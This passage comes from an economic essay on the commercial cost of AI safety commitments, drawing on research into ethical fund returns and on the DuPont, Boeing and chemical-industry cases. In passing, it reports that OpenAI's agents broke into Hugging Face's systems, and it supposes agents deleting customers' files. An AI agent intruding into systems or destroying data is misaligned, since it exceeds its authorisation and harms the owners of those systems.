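The link between safety and growth could also run in the opposite direction, because companies can more easily afford safety commitments as their revenue grows. The earlier estimate for the cost of Anthropic's November staff moves was $150 million a year. Anthropic could have made the same commitment earlier, but it would have taken 39% of the company's revenue in 2024 and about 3% in 2025. At the revenue pace of the third quarter of 2026, it was 0.2%.

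Cash also helps a company survive a delay. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash and other liquid assets before its listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. A small developer that relies on its next model to attract funding might not survive a delay that Anthropic could easily pay for. If only rich firms can afford to wait, the firms that wait will look successful whether or not waiting helped them.

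Even a wealthy AI firm is under pressure to keep selling. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all on computing capacity, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. At its third-quarter pace, its revenue over a year would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than the amount due. Anthropic can draw on its cash for a year or two, but it made these commitments expecting much higher sales, so a long delay would be harder to afford than one would expect from its bank balance.

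## Whether ethical funds earn lower returns

Sales records for AI developers cover only a few firms and a few quarters. Investors have chosen companies on ethical grounds for much longer, and economists have compared their returns with those of ordinary investors since at least the early 1990s. Most of these comparisons concern screened funds, which exclude or select companies on ethical or social grounds, for example by avoiding tobacco companies or favoring companies that pollute less than their competitors. Many of these funds are now labeled sustainable or ESG (environmental, social and governance).

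An ethical fund's return depends on the price it paid for its shares as well as on how the companies performed. Low returns therefore don't always mean that responsible companies do badly, though people often read them that way.

### Why ethical funds might earn less

A fund that excludes some companies has fewer shares to choose from, so it may spread its risk less well. Suppose each share swings by 30% a year for reasons specific to its company, on top of moving with the market. In a fund that holds equal amounts of 500 such shares, most of these swings cancel out, leaving about 1.3%. With 450 shares the figure is 1.4%, and with 50 it is 4.2%. Excluding a tenth of the shares therefore adds very little risk, while a fund that approves only 50 companies takes noticeably more risk for the same expected return.

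That calculation assumes that each share's own price swings are independent of the others'. Excluded companies often belong to the same industry, so a fund without oil companies falls behind when the oil price jumps and gets ahead when it drops, however many other shares the fund holds.

A stronger reason to expect lower returns is that shunned shares become cheaper. If many investors refuse to own tobacco companies, the others have to hold more tobacco shares than they would like. They will do so only if the shares are cheap enough to offer a higher return, which investors who avoid tobacco miss.

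Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2019), in *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium*, a paper that the Journal of Financial Economics published in 2021, turned this idea into a model. Investors care about money, but they also enjoy owning "green" companies, whose activities benefit society, and dislike owning "brown" ones, whose activities harm it. Once share prices have adjusted to these tastes,

expected excess return = β × market premium − (d̄ / a) × g

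The excess return is what a share earns above a safe asset such as a government bond. The market premium is the excess return that investors expect from the whole stock market, and β measures how strongly the share moves with the market. The company's greenness is g, which is zero for the market average and negative for brown companies. Investors' average taste for green shares, weighted by wealth, is d̄, and a measures how much they dislike risk. The greener a share is, the lower its expected return, and the difference grows as investors care more about greenness.

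The last term of the formula, −(d̄ / a) × g, is the share's alpha, the part of its return that its exposure to known risks does not explain. Green shares have a negative alpha and brown shares a positive one.

Pástor and colleagues assume a market premium of 8% and annual market volatility of 20%, so a is 2. If ethical investors with a taste of 0.04 hold half of all wealth and other investors have no such taste, the average taste, d̄, is 0.02. A share with average market risk and a greenness of 1 then has an expected excess return of 7%, compared with 8% for a neutral share. If a safe asset pays 1%, the expected returns are 8% for the green share and 9% for the neutral one.

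The ethical investors in the model accept lower returns because they enjoy what they own. Those who would sacrifice up to four percentage points of return a year for their preferred portfolio give up at most two, because their demand has already made green companies a larger part of the market.

### How researchers measure a penalty

Researchers usually estimate a fund's alpha from its monthly returns. In the simplest version, known as the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), the market is the only source of risk that earns a reward:

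fund return − safe return = alpha + β × (market return − safe return) + error

If the safe return is 3%, the market returns 10% and a fund has a β of 0.8, the model predicts a return of 8.6%. A fund that returned 9% would have an alpha of 0.4%, although it earned less than the market.

Later versions of the CAPM add other factors, because shares in small companies, cheap companies and recent winners have tended to earn more than the original model predicts. Without these factors, if an ethical fund's screens happen to leave it with few cheap companies, the model may show a penalty that has nothing to do with ethics.

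Small penalties are also hard to detect. If a fund's return typically differs from the model's prediction by 6 percentage points in a year, the estimate of its alpha still has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points a year after ten years. Reliably detecting a one-point penalty would take about 144 years of returns from that fund. Combining many funds helps, but the benefit is limited because they own many of the same shares.

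### What screened funds have earned

*Doing Well While Doing Good?* (Hamilton, Jo and Statman, 1993) was one of the first careful comparisons, covering 32 US ethical funds between 1981 and 1990. Under a one-factor method, the 17 funds that started before 1985 had an average alpha of −0.06% a month, compared with −0.14% for similar conventional funds. The 15 newer funds had an average alpha of −0.28%, compared with −0.04%. The older ethical funds were therefore ahead by about one percentage point a year and the newer ones behind by almost three. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study could not rule out a moderate penalty or advantage.

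Bauer, Koedijk and Otten (2005), in *International Evidence on Ethical Mutual Fund Performance and Investment Style*, studied 103 ethical funds in Germany, the UK and the US from 1990 to 2001. Using a four-factor model, which also accounts for company size, share valuation and recent price gains, they found no significant difference in performance between ethical and conventional funds. They did find some evidence that new ethical funds did worse at first and then caught up, which fits the weak results of the newer funds in the earlier US study.

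The size of the penalty also depends on what researchers compare the funds with. Renneboog, ter Horst and Zhang (2008), in *The price of ethics and stakeholder governance*, found that ethical funds in the US, the UK and many other countries lagged their domestic benchmarks by 2.2% to 6.5% a year. But in most countries their risk-adjusted returns did not differ statistically from those of conventional funds.

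Both findings can be true because conventional funds usually lag their benchmarks too. Fund investors pay for management and trading, and benchmark returns don't include those costs. If ethical funds lag by 3% and conventional funds by 2.5%, ethics can explain at most half a percentage point of the ethical funds' shortfall. The full 3% would matter to someone choosing between an ethical fund and a very cheap index fund, but it is weak evidence about ethical companies.

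Ethical funds in France, Japan and Sweden were among the exceptions, doing significantly worse than conventional ones. Ethical funds in these countries and Ireland trailed by about 4% to 7% a year. That gap is much larger than the diversification argument implies for a fund that excludes a modest part of the market, so poor management or bad luck in a small group of young funds may also have contributed.

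*The Price of Ethics* (2007), an earlier version of the same study, describes the sample of 463 funds from 23 countries and offshore centres between January 1991 and December 2003. The researchers checked each fund's screens in its documents and on its website, and contacted managers for more information. They also added eight funds that had closed, because leaving out failed funds overstates the average return. They had data on thousands of conventional funds in the UK and the US, so they could compare ethical funds there with their actual competitors.

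In the 2007 version, the researchers reported that governance and social screens improved risk-adjusted returns, but in the 2008 article they reported that the same screens lowered them. Claims about which screens improve returns therefore deserve more caution than the finding that ethical and conventional funds usually perform alike.

Even if ethical funds do not earn lower returns on average, choosing only from them can be costly for some investors. Geczy, Stambaugh and Levin (2005), in *Investing in Socially Responsible Mutual Funds*, compared the best portfolio an investor could build from US ethical funds alone with the best portfolio from all funds. They expressed the difference as a loss of guaranteed return, which depended on what the investor believed about markets.

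Holding only ethical funds reduced returns by just a few hundredths of a percentage point a month for an investor who believes in the CAPM and doubts that managers can pick winning shares. This investor wants a fund that tracks the whole market, and a mixture of ethical funds can come close to one. The loss was at least 0.3 percentage points a month, or about 3.6 a year, for an investor who thinks that small and cheap companies earn more, because few ethical funds specialised in such companies. This investor still lost 0.16 points a month with only a third of the portfolio in ethical funds. Accepting only funds that excluded alcohol, tobacco or gambling added 0.1 points a month or more to the loss.

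An investor who trusted past results completely lost more than ten percentage points a month by holding only ethical funds, because the funds with the best records were not ethical ones. This is a limiting case, since hardly anyone should believe that a fund's best years will continue unchanged. At the other extreme, an investor assumed that managers had no skill and had to choose between an equal mixture of ethical funds and an equal mixture of other funds. This investor preferred the ethical mixture because those funds traded less and so had lower costs.

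In a note to the journal version, Geczy and colleagues (2021) wrote that only eight of 99 sustainable US equity funds in 2019 specialised in cheap companies and only seven in small ones. They added that their study did not try to test whether sustainable investments perform better or worse. The losses they found come from the limited range of funds on offer, so an investor restricted to ethical funds could hold too few small or cheap shares even if the companies in those funds were excellent businesses.

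Revelli and Viviani's meta-analysis, *Financial performance of socially responsible investing (SRI)* (2015), combined 85 studies containing 190 comparisons. It found that considering social responsibility neither helped nor hurt the performance of share portfolios. Performance may still differ between kinds of fund, but an average effect near zero makes a large general penalty unlikely.

### Shares that investors avoid

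If ethical investors depress the price of the shares they avoid, those shares should earn unusually high returns. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) tested this with "sin stocks", which are shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, these returned an average of 2.5% a year more than comparable shares between 1926 and 2006, after adjusting for risk.

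The researchers argued that social norms explain the difference. Pension funds and other institutions that face public scrutiny held fewer of these shares, and stock analysts covered them less. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer with a reputation for recklessness. If large institutions refused to own it, it would have to offer its remaining investors a higher return, which would raise its cost of capital.

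Blitz and Fabozzi (2017) offered another explanation in *Sin Stocks Revisited*. They found that sin stocks' returns are no longer anomalous in a five-factor model, which accounts for the high returns of very profitable companies and of companies that invest cautiously, as well as for the market, size and cheapness. Swedroe's *Sin Stocks Are Profitable* describes a similar analysis by Richey, in which the yearly alpha of vice stocks was 2.9% in the CAPM, 2.8% with three factors and 2.5% with four, but only 0.1% with five.

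On this account, sin stocks earned high returns because tobacco and alcohol companies were profitable and spent little on expansion, and any company with those traits would have done as well. An ethical fund that avoided sin stocks would still have earned less unless it bought similar companies in other industries. But the high returns would not show that shunning a company raises its cost of capital.

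The factor result doesn't fully settle the dispute, because it shows that sin stocks earned about as much as other profitable companies' shares but doesn't explain why those shares earned so much. Sin stocks also kept their lead between 2009 and 2018, when ethical investing was growing quickly. If more investors were shunning them, that would have pushed their prices down, so shunning alone can't explain their strong returns in that period unless their higher yearly income made up for the falling prices.

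### Private impact funds

Private funds that aim for social benefits as well as profit show the clearest penalty. In *Impact Investing*, Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) compared 159 such funds with conventional venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies. The impact funds' internal rate of return, a yearly rate that accounts for when money goes in and comes out, was 4.7 percentage points lower. For example, $100 invested for ten years would grow to about $311 at 12% a year, but to about $202 at 7.3%.

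The researchers also estimated that investors choosing a fund were willing to give up 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points of return a year, which suggests that much of the penalty was deliberate. Development organisations, foundations and public pension funds were among the investors most willing to accept lower returns.

A penalty of this size could arise because an impact fund pays more than other investors for a stake in the same company, which would benefit the company. The fund might instead back companies that other investors reject because they will earn less. Either would lower the fund's return, so the researchers can't tell the two apart from their main comparison. Private funds also choose a few dozen companies at most, while a screened stock market fund may hold hundreds, so a private fund's ethical aims have more influence on what it owns.

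### Results since 2024

Newer studies of stock market funds still find little difference in returns. The investment blogger Klement describes a study by Boateng and colleagues (2024) of all US equity funds open to ordinary investors between 1999 and 2022. Among funds with similar market risk, ESG funds usually earned 0.2% to 0.3% a year less. A more demanding test, designed for data with many more funds than time periods, found no statistically significant difference. If the gap is real, losing 0.25% a year would leave an investor with about 5% less after 20 years, a much smaller penalty than for private impact funds.

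Yang and Yasuda (2026), in *Decoding Sustainable Investment Strategies*, used a language model to sort 1,523 US sustainable funds by the purpose stated in their prospectuses. Financial funds, which held 88% of the assets, used ESG information to improve returns or manage risk. Moral funds, with 10%, avoided industries such as tobacco or weapons. Impact funds, with 2%, tried to change how companies behave. The researchers found no meaningful differences in risk-adjusted performance between the types.

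Investors in ethical funds reacted less to returns when adding or withdrawing money. This fits the idea that they get something besides profit from what they own. Ethical shareholders could also help a company because they may be slower to sell after a bad year.

The most recent returns are mixed. The Irish Times' *The bottom line still counts* (2026), an advertiser-supported report, quotes figures from the Irish investment firm Davy. Responsible strategies returned 11.4% a year over five years, compared with 13.1% for shares in developed countries generally. Over ten years the figures were 11.1% and 11.3%. If both periods ended on the same date, responsible strategies earned about 10.8% a year in the first five years, compared with about 9.5% for the wider market.

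Davy's figures are weaker evidence than the academic studies because Davy manages responsible portfolios and the figures don't adjust for risk. Regional holdings also affect returns over short periods. According to the same report, Morgan Stanley found that sustainable funds beat traditional ones in the first half of 2025 because they held more European shares. The returns from the good half-year and the poor five years don't show whether responsible companies became better or worse businesses.

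### What a low return means for the company

A simple company shows why a penalty for the fund can be an advantage for the firm. Suppose a company earns $9 a year for ever and pays it all to its shareholders. Its value is

value = yearly earnings / required return

The required return is the yearly return investors insist on before they will buy. If they require 9% from a company that pays them $9 a year indefinitely, the company is worth $9 / 0.09 = $100. If ethical investors like the company and accept 8%, it is worth $9 / 0.08 = $112.50. A fund that buys at that price earns 8% a year, one point less than the market offers elsewhere. Researchers would record this lower return as a penalty, although the company has lost no customers and its shares are worth 12.5% more.

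A lower required return helps the company when it sells new shares. To raise $9, it would have to promise new shareholders $0.81 of its yearly earnings at a required return of 9%, but only $0.72 at 8%. It can spend the difference on safety or on competing. In the model by Pástor and colleagues, investment likewise moves from brown companies to green ones as green capital becomes cheaper. Managers who want a higher share price have a reason to make their companies greener, even if no shareholder asks them to.

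The table gives the company's value for several combinations of earnings and required return.

| Yearly earnings | Required return | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $9.00 | 9% | $100.00 |
| $9.00 | 8% | $112.50 |
| $8.00 | 8% | $100.00 |
| $7.20 | 9% | $80.00 |
| $7.20 | 8% | $90.00 |

In the third row, a safety commitment has cut the company's earnings by a ninth, and cheaper capital has exactly offset the loss. Its shareholders are no worse off than if it had never made the commitment, but its share of customers' spending may have fallen.

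The fourth row shows how normal fund returns can hide a company's loss of customers. Suppose rivals take a fifth of its business, cutting its earnings from $9 to $7.20, and no investor cares about its ethics. As soon as investors learn of the lost business, the company's value falls from $100 to $80, and its existing shareholders lose 20%. Someone who then buys at $80 and receives $7.20 a year earns 9%, the same as on any other share. A fund that bought after the news would therefore show no penalty, and a study that began then would find normal returns.

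Share prices reflect what investors expect, so a company can lose customers year after year without giving its shareholders poor returns, provided that investors expected the decline. Likewise, if investors expect a careful company to win customers, its share price rises at once, and later buyers earn only an ordinary return.

A growing company's value is much more sensitive to changes in the return investors require than that of a company with flat earnings. Suppose a company will earn $9 next year and its earnings then grow by 4% a year. Its value is next year's earnings divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. At a required return of 9% that is $9 / 0.05 = $180, and at 8% it is $9 / 0.04 = $225, a gain of 25%. But if the safety commitment that lowers the required return also slows growth from 4% to 3%, the value falls back to $180. Investors value AI developers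 mainly for profits they expect years from now, so a small lasting loss of growth could cancel the gain from a much lower required return.

The example also helps explain how ethical funds can do well for years and then fall behind. When investors begin to accept a return of 8% instead of 9%, the company's value rises immediately from $100 to $112.50. Existing shareholders gain 12.5% and then earn 8% a year, while a neutral share keeps earning 9% and needs almost 13 years to catch up. A study of the first ten years would find higher returns from ethical investing, although anyone who bought after the price rise could expect less than the market return.

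Davy's figures fit this pattern, with a strong early period followed by a weak one, though two five-year periods can't show that changing tastes were the cause. Pástor and colleagues suggest checking investor surveys or flows of money into and out of ESG funds. If large amounts of money were flowing in while the funds did well, part of their success probably came from rising prices and can't continue indefinitely.

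### How much cheaper capital could be worth to an AI developer

If the investors who put $81 billion into Anthropic's listing had accepted a return one percentage point lower because they approved of its caution, the company would have saved about $810 million a year. That is more than five times the estimated pay of the staff it moved to safety work.

A full point is probably too high, because the earlier example assumed that ethical investors owned half of all wealth. Pegoraro, Rizzo and Zambrana (2024) calculate in *Perceived Corporate Values* that ESG funds managed $352 billion at the end of 2021, or 8% of the money in active US funds that buy American shares. If investors with a taste of 0.04 owned 8% of all wealth, the formula would lower the required return by only 0.16 points, from 9% to 8.84%. The company earning $9 a year would be worth $101.81 instead of $100, and the saving on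 $81 billion would be about $130 million a year.

Even that figure is probably too high, because active funds are only part of the market and many ESG funds mainly seek returns. Pegoraro and colleagues cite Berk and Van Binsbergen, who concluded that there is too little socially responsible capital to affect companies' cost of capital. When ethical investors sell a share, its price has to fall only slightly before other investors buy it.

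Evidence from bonds suggests that ethical investments can earn lower returns. Pástor and colleagues cite two studies which found that green bonds, whose proceeds pay for environmental projects, tend to offer slightly lower yields than ordinary ones. Two other studies they cite found that greener companies had a lower cost of capital, estimated from share prices and profit forecasts. These investors accepted lower returns for environmental benefits, and they may not value AI safety as highly.

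An investor might also accept a lower return from a careful developer for financial reasons. Pástor and colleagues make this argument about climate change. If climate damage worsens unexpectedly and governments respond with strict rules, polluting companies lose value just when investors are worse off, so investors want a higher return for holding them. A careless AI developer could be risky in the same way if an accident would lead to new laws and lawsuits that hurt it in particular. If the rules affected every developer equally, the careful ones would be just as risky, and investors would not accept a lower return from them for this reason.

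### Why fund results say little about AI safety

Most ethical screens exclude whole industries. A fund that excludes tobacco drops every tobacco company, even if one is much more honest about health risks than the others. The returns of funds that exclude weapons makers or oil companies therefore can't show whether an AI developer that takes more care than its rivals loses ground to them. A fund that excluded AI would have the same limitation, because it would sell careful and careless developers alike.

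Yang and Yasuda's results qualify this point. Moral funds, which typically exclude industries, hold only 10% of sustainable assets. Financial funds hold most of the money, and they lean towards companies with high ESG ratings, so they do choose between rivals. But the ratings combine many subjects, such as emissions and labour relations, and raters often disagree. In 2021 the correlation between sustainability ratings from Morningstar and Refinitiv, two leading providers, was only 0.17. A developer that delayed a model for safety testing might therefore get little or no credit from raters.

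Pegoraro and colleagues addressed the question more directly by studying how companies behave instead of what they sell. They matched each ESG fund with a mixture of conventional funds that held nearly the same shares, and treated the remaining differences as choices made for ethical reasons. They then added up these differences for each company to measure how responsible it seemed to ESG fund managers.

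When this measure rose by a typical amount, the company's risk of future regulatory fines fell by about 0.22 percentage points and its risk of lawsuits by about 0.24. Its shares earned 0.075 percentage points less in the next quarter, after adjusting for risk. The fund managers seem to have recognised safer conduct before it showed up in court records, and to have accepted lower returns for it. If it lasted, the shortfall would be about 0.3% a year, close to the gap Boateng and colleagues first found for ESG funds as a whole.

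Lower returns could be good or bad news for a careful company. Its shares may have returned less because the funds' buying had already raised the price, or because being careful reduced profits by more than investors expected. Fines and lawsuits are also easier to observe than AI safety, because serious AI accidents are rare.

A single company also has little effect on a fund's return. If an AI developer makes up 2% of a fund and loses a fifth of its value, the fund loses 0.4%. That loss would be too small to notice in the earlier example, where a typical fund's return strayed from the model's prediction by 6% a year. A safety delay could therefore badly damage one developer without visibly affecting the returns of the funds that own it.

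Studying the developers' shares would avoid this dilution, but Anthropic's price history is too short and OpenAI has none. Studies of individual companies in other industries can at least track profits and customers, which fund returns mostly leave out.

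## How firms in other industries fared after spending on safety

Skipping a safety measure saves a firm money at first, but how much the firm pays later depends on who is harmed, how soon the harm appears and whether anyone can trace it to the firm. These conditions differ between industries, which helps explain why some firms have recovered the cost of safety while others have profited by avoiding it.

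### The average link between conduct and profit

Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh's *Does it pay to be good...and does it matter?* (2009) combined 251 studies of whether companies that treat workers, communities and the environment well also do well financially. The average correlation was 0.13 and the median 0.09, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. With correlations this weak, differences in conduct account for only 1% or 2% of the differences in financial performance. The link was even weaker in the 106 studies from the latest decade. According to the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *Does it pay to be good?*, the analysis found no evidence that good conduct lowers financial performance.

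A positive correlation between good conduct and profits doesn't show that good conduct raises profits. As with AI developers' safety grades, the link may arise because richer firms can afford to spend more on good conduct, or because talented managers are good at both.

The link between companies' conduct and their profits was markedly stronger only for misdeeds that had come to light. A company that profits from a harm nobody has discovered would look profitable and well behaved in these studies. The chemical company DuPont, for example, scored highly on environmental measures in the decades when it was releasing a toxic chemical into drinking water.

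### Inspections chosen at random

California offers a better test, because its workplace safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Because the selection was random, the inspected firms were unlikely to have been richer or better managed to begin with.

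Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. If both figures describe the same workplaces, the cost per injury was about 19% lower, so the injuries were probably less serious. The researchers found no reduction in sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. According to Scientific American's *Job Killer?*, inspected firms had slight gains in sales and survival, and the researchers estimated that similar inspections nationwide would save about $6 billion.

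The comparison could still have missed a small loss of sales. If sales growth typically varied by 30 percentage points between firms, a comparison of this size would reliably detect only differences of about six points or more.

The experiment resembles unilateral restraint in that inspected firms had to fix hazards while many of their competitors did not. The inspected firms did not visibly fall behind. But a machine guard or a training session costs far less than postponing a product. The firms were also small, each with a single plant, according to Harvard's summary of the study (2012), and none was racing to release a new product before a rival.

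Workplace injuries also give an employer an unusually strong reason to be careful. An injury is usually obvious at once, everyone knows where it happened, and the employer pays part of the cost through its insurance. The closest equivalent in AI is an agent that deletes a customer's files. But if a model helps someone attack a third party, the victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

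### Close shareholder votes

Shareholders of US companies can propose social policies, such as a ban on discrimination or a cut in emissions, and vote on them at annual meetings. *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer, 2013) compared companies where such proposals narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. A company where 50.1% voted in favour should be much like one where 49.9% did, so chance largely decides which of them adopts the policy. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

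Flammer collected 2,729 proposals from between 1997 and 2012. On the day of the meeting, shares in companies where a proposal narrowly passed returned 0.92 percentage points more than shares in companies where one narrowly failed. The votes were not binding, and companies had about a 52% chance of carrying out a proposal. Flammer therefore estimated that carrying one out raised a company's value by

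0.92% / 0.52 ≈ 1.77%

This step assumes that a vote affects a company's value only if the company acts on it.

Sales growth and labour productivity also rose after the votes, which is more direct evidence about market position than share prices are. The gains in value were larger at companies that had previously done little. If AI developers follow the same pattern, a firm with few safety practices would gain more from its first serious one than Anthropic would from adding another.

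*Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Cao, Liang and Zhan, 2016) compared rivals of firms where shareholder proposals on social responsibility narrowly passed with rivals of firms where they narrowly failed. When a proposal passed, rivals' shares did worse, and rivals had higher social responsibility scores the following year. Both effects were stronger for rivals under more competitive pressure. This is roughly what we would expect from Amodei's "race to the top."

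Newer work casts doubt on these results. Berkovitch, King and Valentini (2026), in *Does CSR Improve Financial Performance?*, repeated three earlier analyses of close votes, then extended them to more years and applied each company's own rules for passing a proposal. They found no consistent evidence that investors value a company more or less after such a vote.

The main weakness of the method is that close votes are rare. About three-quarters of the proposals Flammer studied won less than 20% of the vote, and only 61 came within five percentage points of the threshold. If 30 fell on each side and a share price typically moves 2% a day for unrelated reasons, the difference between the two groups' average returns would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so chance could plausibly produce a gap of 0.92 percentage points. Flammer also used the other proposals to estimate how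 returns vary with the vote, but that estimate depends on the shape of the curve fitted to them.

Berkovitch and colleagues examined investors' reactions, so their result doesn't directly contradict the later rise in sales. But that rise depends on the same few votes. In the published version of *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, Flammer also warned that proposals decided by close votes differ from the rest, so the results may not hold for other social responsibility proposals. None of the examples resembles an AI developer's decision to withhold its best model. The votes are better evidence on whether customers and employees reward a company for a modest, visible improvement.

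### DuPont's profitable pollution

Two well-documented cases show how much the timing and visibility of harm matter. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the toxic chemical PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon and released it into the air, ground and water around a plant in West Virginia. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents released in lawsuits to reconstruct DuPont's decision to pollute.

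DuPont learned in 1984 that PFOA had reached local drinking water. It already knew that the chemical was toxic and built up in human blood. Executives considered whether to stop using PFOA, incinerate the waste or continue as before. They chose to continue, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

If DuPont had stopped using the chemical C8, it would have put $100 million to $200 million of yearly profit at risk. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, a total that Shapira and Zingales value at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They estimate that the pollution did at least $369 million of harm, counting only certain diseases among 70,000 people living nearby, so the incinerator would clearly have been worth its cost to society.

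DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in settlements, penalties and health monitoring, but the payments came late. Shapira and Zingales convert them to 1984 money at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on safe government debt at the time. The roughly $473 million of 2005 costs shrinks to about $66 million, and the $670 million settlement of 2017 to about $31 million. The total is close to $100 million. A company interested only in its shareholders' money would therefore have bought the incinerator only if it thought its chance of having to pay was above

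$18.8 million / $100 million ≈ 19%

If the same payments had come due after five years, they would have been worth about $717 million in 1984, and the threshold would have been under 3%. A court would probably have awarded less in 1989, but the comparison shows how much delay reduces the incentive to take care.

Secrecy also reduced the chance that DuPont would have to pay. An in-house lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving written evidence about PFOA. When scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the chemical's effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales identify four unlikely events that led to the large payments, including a new legal doctrine in West Virginia and a lawyer whose usual clients were companies like DuPont. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

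That figure is probably too low, because it covers only the way DuPont was actually caught. Another lawyer or another state might have exposed the company later. Nobody knows what odds of detection the executives assumed. Shapira and Zingales also set lost reputation to zero in this calculation. At a 6.25% chance of detection, the incinerator would have paid for itself if exposure had also cost DuPont about $200 million in lost business, in 1984 money. They doubt the loss would have been that large, since other studies find that companies lose little reputation when they harm outsiders instead of their own customers or investors.

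Competition hardly explains DuPont's choice not to install the incinerator, which would have cost less than 2% of the estimated value of the Teflon profits. The parallel with AI is strongest for harms that are slow, spread over many people and hard to link to one model, such as damage to users' mental health. It is weak when an agent breaks into a known company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, because such attacks leave digital evidence and can become public within weeks.

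### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The American aircraft maker Boeing suffered the consequences of its haste much sooner. Its European rival Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010 and quickly won large orders. Boeing responded in 2011 by deciding to put new engines on its existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the new version, the 737 MAX, handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. On the original MAX, the software relied on one sensor at a time.

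Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and it stayed out of service in the United States for about 20 months. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to the crashes.

Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding of the 737 MAX would cost it more than $18 billion. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, most of it compensation for airlines. Boeing's share of the commercial aircraft delivered by the two companies, Boeing and Airbus, also fell from 50% in 2018, when Boeing delivered 806 and Airbus 800, to 31% in 2019, when Boeing delivered 380 and Airbus 863.

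More pilot training could have cost Boeing much less than the $18 billion it lost. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, which would come to $300 million on an order of 300 aircraft. Paying that would have made sense if the training cut the chance of the loss by at least about 1.7 percentage points. The true cost was probably higher, since some airlines might have bought from Airbus instead. Still, Boeing's loss doesn't prove that its gamble was unprofitable in expectation, because Boeing might have judged the danger to be tiny.

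The 737 MAX crashes killed passengers and crew of airlines that were Boeing's direct customers. Flight recorders helped investigators trace the crashes to the software within months. If an AI agent caused a sudden, public disaster inside a customer's business, the cause could be similarly easy to trace. But airlines that wanted to leave Boeing had to join a long queue at Airbus, while many AI customers can move work to another model within days. An AI developer could therefore lose business faster than Boeing did, and could also win it back faster, since airlines keep the planes they order for decades.

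### When safety spending pays for itself

The cases suggest a rough test. A safety measure pays for itself if

cost < routine savings + p × (legal costs + lost profit) / (1 + d)^t

Here p is how much the measure reduces the firm's chance of having to pay for a serious harm, t is the number of years before it would pay, and d is the yearly return it could earn on its money elsewhere. The Californian firms gained mainly through routine savings. For DuPont, p was small and t was large. Boeing faced enormous costs within two years of the MAX entering service.

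| Case | Who suffered | How soon harm showed | Link to the firm | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian workplaces | Employees | Usually at once | Obvious | An agent damages a customer's files |
| DuPont | Neighbours | Over decades | Hidden until lawsuits | Slow harm to users or the public |
| Boeing | Passengers and crew | 17 months after the MAX entered service | Established within months | A sudden disaster inside a customer's systems |

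In an earlier example, a six-week delay to an AI model cost $2.3 billion. If a serious accident would cost the developer $18 billion, as the MAX cost Boeing, the delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of the accident by about 13 percentage points. If the developer would bear that cost only after ten years, and could earn 10% a year in the meantime, the reduction has to be about 33 points. By contrast, classifiers costing $80 million a year would break even by preventing one immediate loss of that size every 225 years. Cheap safeguards that run continuously are therefore much easier to justify commercially than long delays.

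Limited liability further weakens the incentive to prevent the worst harms, because shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a fifth of it. Spending to prevent such a disaster could be worth many times its cost to society and still lose the company money. A race to be first makes this worse, because safety measures reduce the company's sales immediately.

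### Pledges without enforcement

Chemical companies also tried to improve safety together. The industry had a poor public image after a gas leak in 1984 killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. According to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), the industry's American trade association responded in 1989 by starting Responsible Care, a programme that committed members to better environmental and safety practices.

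*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, did not improve their environmental performance faster than non-members. Lenox told Duke's student newspaper that the study sampled 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for differences in plant size and type of product (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Membership cost little, and the programme could not enforce its rules. One member, the paper company Georgia-Pacific, told the newspaper that it still considered the programme effective.

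According to Lenox, industry self-regulation programmes struggle because an accident at one company damages the reputation of all of them, so each would like the others to pay for safety. Companies with poor records also have the most to gain from joining, because membership makes them look better. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

AI developers also suffer from each other's accidents, but it is harder to measure whether they keep their promises. US law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases, so researchers could compare members of the industry's self-regulation programme with non-members. AI developers have no such public record of near misses or unsafe behaviour in training. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the programmes that work rely on pressure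 from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance. Embedded evaluators could check compliance at AI companies, but only a customer, regulator or court could penalise a company for what they found.

Pledges that nobody enforces don't help the firm that keeps them. If its rivals sign the same pledge but spend nothing on it, that firm bears the cost alone.

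## Private and listed firms

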